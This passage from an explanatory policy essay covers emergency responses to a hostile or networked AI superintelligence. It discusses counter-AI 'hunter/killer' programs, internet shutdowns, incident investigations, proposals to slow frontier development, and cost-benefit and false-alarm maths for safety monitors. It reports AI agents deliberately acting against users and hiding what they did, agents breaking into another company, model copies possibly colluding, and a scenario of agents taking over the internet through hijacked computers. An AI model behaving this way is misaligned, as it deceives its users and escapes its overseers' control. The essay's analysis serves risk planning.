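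Governments could also fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while its opponent might have to steal computing power. But an AI with enough independence to win might not stay under human control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are speculative and could become a new problem.

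Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so prevention and planning are essential. If countries had already agreed on what to do, each could act quickly within its own borders, and nobody would need to attempt a worldwide shutdown alone. The people carrying out the plan would also need a way to communicate without the internet.

Stopping a networked superintelligence could be more disruptive than stopping Vermeer's hostile AI, because most of the network's agents might be doing work their owners want. Shutting them down would interrupt deliveries and payments as well as the dangerous activity. But a network might also be easier to disable. Vermeer objects that an internet shutdown would contain a self-copying AI without destroying it. A network's special ability would depend on the connections between its agents, so cutting them could remove that ability for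 as long as they stayed cut, unless a large enough cluster of agents ran inside one data centre.

### Investigating what went wrong

Recovery also includes finding out why an incident happened, to prevent a repeat. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

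As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training. They would need full transcripts, interviews with staff, access to training data and permission to run the models. They could also retrain a model without part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

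The July investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of this because they could not run the main model and did not examine its training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. If a network had many owners, investigators would need records from all of them, and some might refuse to share them or might not have kept any.

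### Calls to slow development

An emergency plan is more useful if there is time to build it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement for urging preparation while leaving open whether to slow down immediately. People who disagreed about the present danger could therefore sign it.

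The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would gain more by slowing down together than by racing each other. A binding agreement, with a way to check that everyone keeps it, would solve the problem. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration.

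In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further than the employees and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI models now. He worried about AI's growing role in developing its successors, and about what a stronger version of the July group could do. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months agents might take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

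Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He proposed three steps.

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would do the same.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that US companies might need exemptions from competition law to do this.
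- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei was doubtful about this step.

Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve safety. But he also thinks American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. They can use up that lead only once, and the Singapore Consensus puts the best open models, many of them Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A two-year delay would therefore probably require China's cooperation.

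The AI Futures Project's plan for 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on that cooperation. It proposes that the United States and China pause the most advanced AI research together for a couple of years and check that nobody cheats. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. But it adds that existing AI could drive years of economic growth even during a pause, if there were more data centres and other infrastructure.

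For a networked superintelligence, that growth is a weakness of any plan that limits only new models, because businesses could keep connecting existing agents and improving their orchestrators. In the earlier illustration, which used made-up numbers, superintelligence came from an unplanned group in 1.6% of futures in which one company's research accelerated sharply, and in 2.0% of the others. Preventing the acceleration would slightly raise the chance of this outcome, but would cut the chance of it happening *suddenly* from about 1.3% to 0.6%. In this illustration, slowing down mainly gives people more time to notice and respond.

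### Opponents and international appeals

President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Both reactions treat AI as a race between countries. The risk of falling behind is real, but winning would do a government little good if it then lost control of the technology.

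Other critics doubt that anyone can control the pace. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can are "deluding themselves". OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop some work for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence about whether several rivals could stay slow for a year while investors waited for returns.

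In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive suggested slowing down. Outside evaluators would help with this problem only if they could publish unfavorable results. Qubit reports that Anthropic would not edit the evaluators' findings but could remove sensitive material, as it did with much of METR's evidence.

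Some companies now ask for laws as well. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, and Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate straight away, without waiting for Congress.

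International commitments are still weak. Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

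Shared alerts about a network that crosses borders would be useful even without an agreement to slow development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a far more demanding measure, an "off switch" that would let countries monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and might later allow a worldwide halt. Countries could build the switch without committing to use it, but they would first have to trust one another with information about their data centres.

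### Institutions that take years to build

Some preparations need to start long before an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology might speed up this much while parliaments, courts and human conversation continue at their current speed.

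MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend six kinds of preparation:

- preventing a few people from gaining extreme power, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries;
- making the people who control AI more responsible and accountable;
- building AI tools that help groups understand problems and reach agreements;
- removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI;
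- starting to design institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings;
- helping people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve.

They accept that a well-behaved superintelligence could solve some of these problems later. But other problems would arise before it existed, and an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone has gained that power.

These aims can conflict with emergency planning. Spreading data centres among many countries makes it harder for one government to seize control, but also makes a dangerous network harder to stop. AI advisers could help officials understand an alarm at any hour, but officials would need some advisers that did not depend on the network that caused it.

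### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that a networked superintelligence would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would avert a share s of it. If p is the probability of the event, the precaution saves psL on average. It pays if psL is greater than C, or

p > C / (sL).

In words, a measure pays if the probability exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would avert.

The table assumes a loss of 1,000 units ($1 trillion if one unit is $1 billion) and measures that would each halve it. It compares measures at three prices with the low, middle and high results from the earlier illustration.

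| Cost | Pays above | At 0.02% | At 0.84% | At 11.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 2% | No | No | Yes |
| 100 | 20% | No | No | No |

Such a measure is worth up to 4.2 at the middle estimate, 0.1 at the lowest and 58.5 at the highest. If this event is the only reason for the measure, someone who holds the lowest estimate and someone who holds the highest should both accept it at a cost of 0.05 and reject it at a cost of 100. Their disagreement matters only if it costs between 0.1 and 58.5.

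The thresholds rise if a measure works less well. If a measure that costs 1 averted only 5% of the loss, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of the event were above 2%, rather than 0.2%. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 US experts in three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism overall. A networked superintelligence might also be harmless. If only one in four caused the loss, every threshold would be four times as high.

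### Measures that serve several purposes

Most real precautions have other uses, and this often matters more than the exact probability. If B is the value of a measure's other benefits, the rule becomes

p > (C − B) / (sL).

If a measure costs 1 and saves 0.9 by limiting ordinary cyberattacks, the threshold falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. A measure whose other benefits exceed its cost is worth taking even if a networked superintelligence is impossible.

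Tested backups, emergency contacts and a quick way to stop rented computers probably belong in this group, because they also help against criminals and software faults. After its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI could justify its monitoring without a forecast of superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States, one that avoids disaster whatever course AI takes and keeps as many options open as possible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that resilience can be part of a country's competitive strength, so it does not have to come at the expense of progress.

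In the same formula, harmful side effects count as negative benefits. A slowdown that cost 1 unit to administer but delayed 20 units' worth of medical and economic progress would be worthwhile only if p were above 4.2%. People who favour a measure also tend to overestimate its other benefits, so estimates of B deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of p.

### Waiting for better evidence

An expensive measure that isn't worth buying today can be worth buying next year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents are close to forming a dangerous network. If they are, the probability of the event is 40%, and if they aren't, it is 1%. The average is 4.9%, so a measure that would halve the loss of 1,000 would save about 25 on average, far less than its cost of 100.

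Suppose a year of research would reveal which case is true. In the dangerous case, the measure would save 200 and cost 100, a net gain of 100. Since that case has a 10% chance, the research is worth up to 10 in advance. But if the delay meant the measure could avert only a quarter of the loss, it would save only 100, which equals its cost, and the research would be worth nothing.

It can therefore make sense to spend a little now in order to act quickly later. Spending 2 to draft the agreements and test the equipment would be well worth it here if it kept the measure fully effective. This is also the best argument for "Pacing the Frontier", because preparing to slow down takes few resources compared with actually slowing down. The research would have to include experiments with groups of separately owned agents, since we would learn little about networks from a year of better scores for single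 models.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Waiting is most dangerous when a mistake would be permanent. If a network shut down a country's banks for a week, the government could compensate people and improve its rules. People could not correct their mistake if a network permanently took control from them, so the loss L should include everything they would otherwise have done.

However, a large enough L makes the rule useless. If the loss is one billion units, a measure that costs 100 units and halves the loss is worth buying whenever the probability of disaster is above 0.00002%. Almost any imagined disaster could pass that test, including ones that contradict each other. A government with a limited budget still has to compare how much each measure would reduce the danger for the same spending. It should also ask for some evidence that a measure would work, however terrible the disaster.

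Slowing AI development could also do permanent harm. If AI speeds up medicine, some people will die during a slowdown who would otherwise have lived. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. A short pause in only the most dangerous work would delay medical progress less than a general pause.

### The cost of a false alarm

An operator can also use the threshold to decide when to respond to an alarm. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the cost of a halt and D is the damage the halt would prevent, the operator should halt if q is greater than H/D.

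Suppose that one job in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the job is dangerous is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

If stopping one job causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the operator should stop it whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. A single alarm is enough to justify that, even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. Disconnecting a whole country's cloud computers might cause a loss of 500, which would raise the threshold to 50%. If a second monitor that makes independent mistakes also raised an alarm, the chance of real danger would rise to about 49.5%, just under the threshold, and a third would raise it to 99%. Monitors built on the same model would probably share many mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of danger.

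False alarms also cause harm that is easy to overlook. Staff who lose their work every week will look for ways around the halt system. A government could use a supposed emergency to disconnect its opponents. The more drastic options in Vermeer's paper could not be undone after a false alarm, because other countries might respond to a nuclear explosion before anyone had time to explain it.
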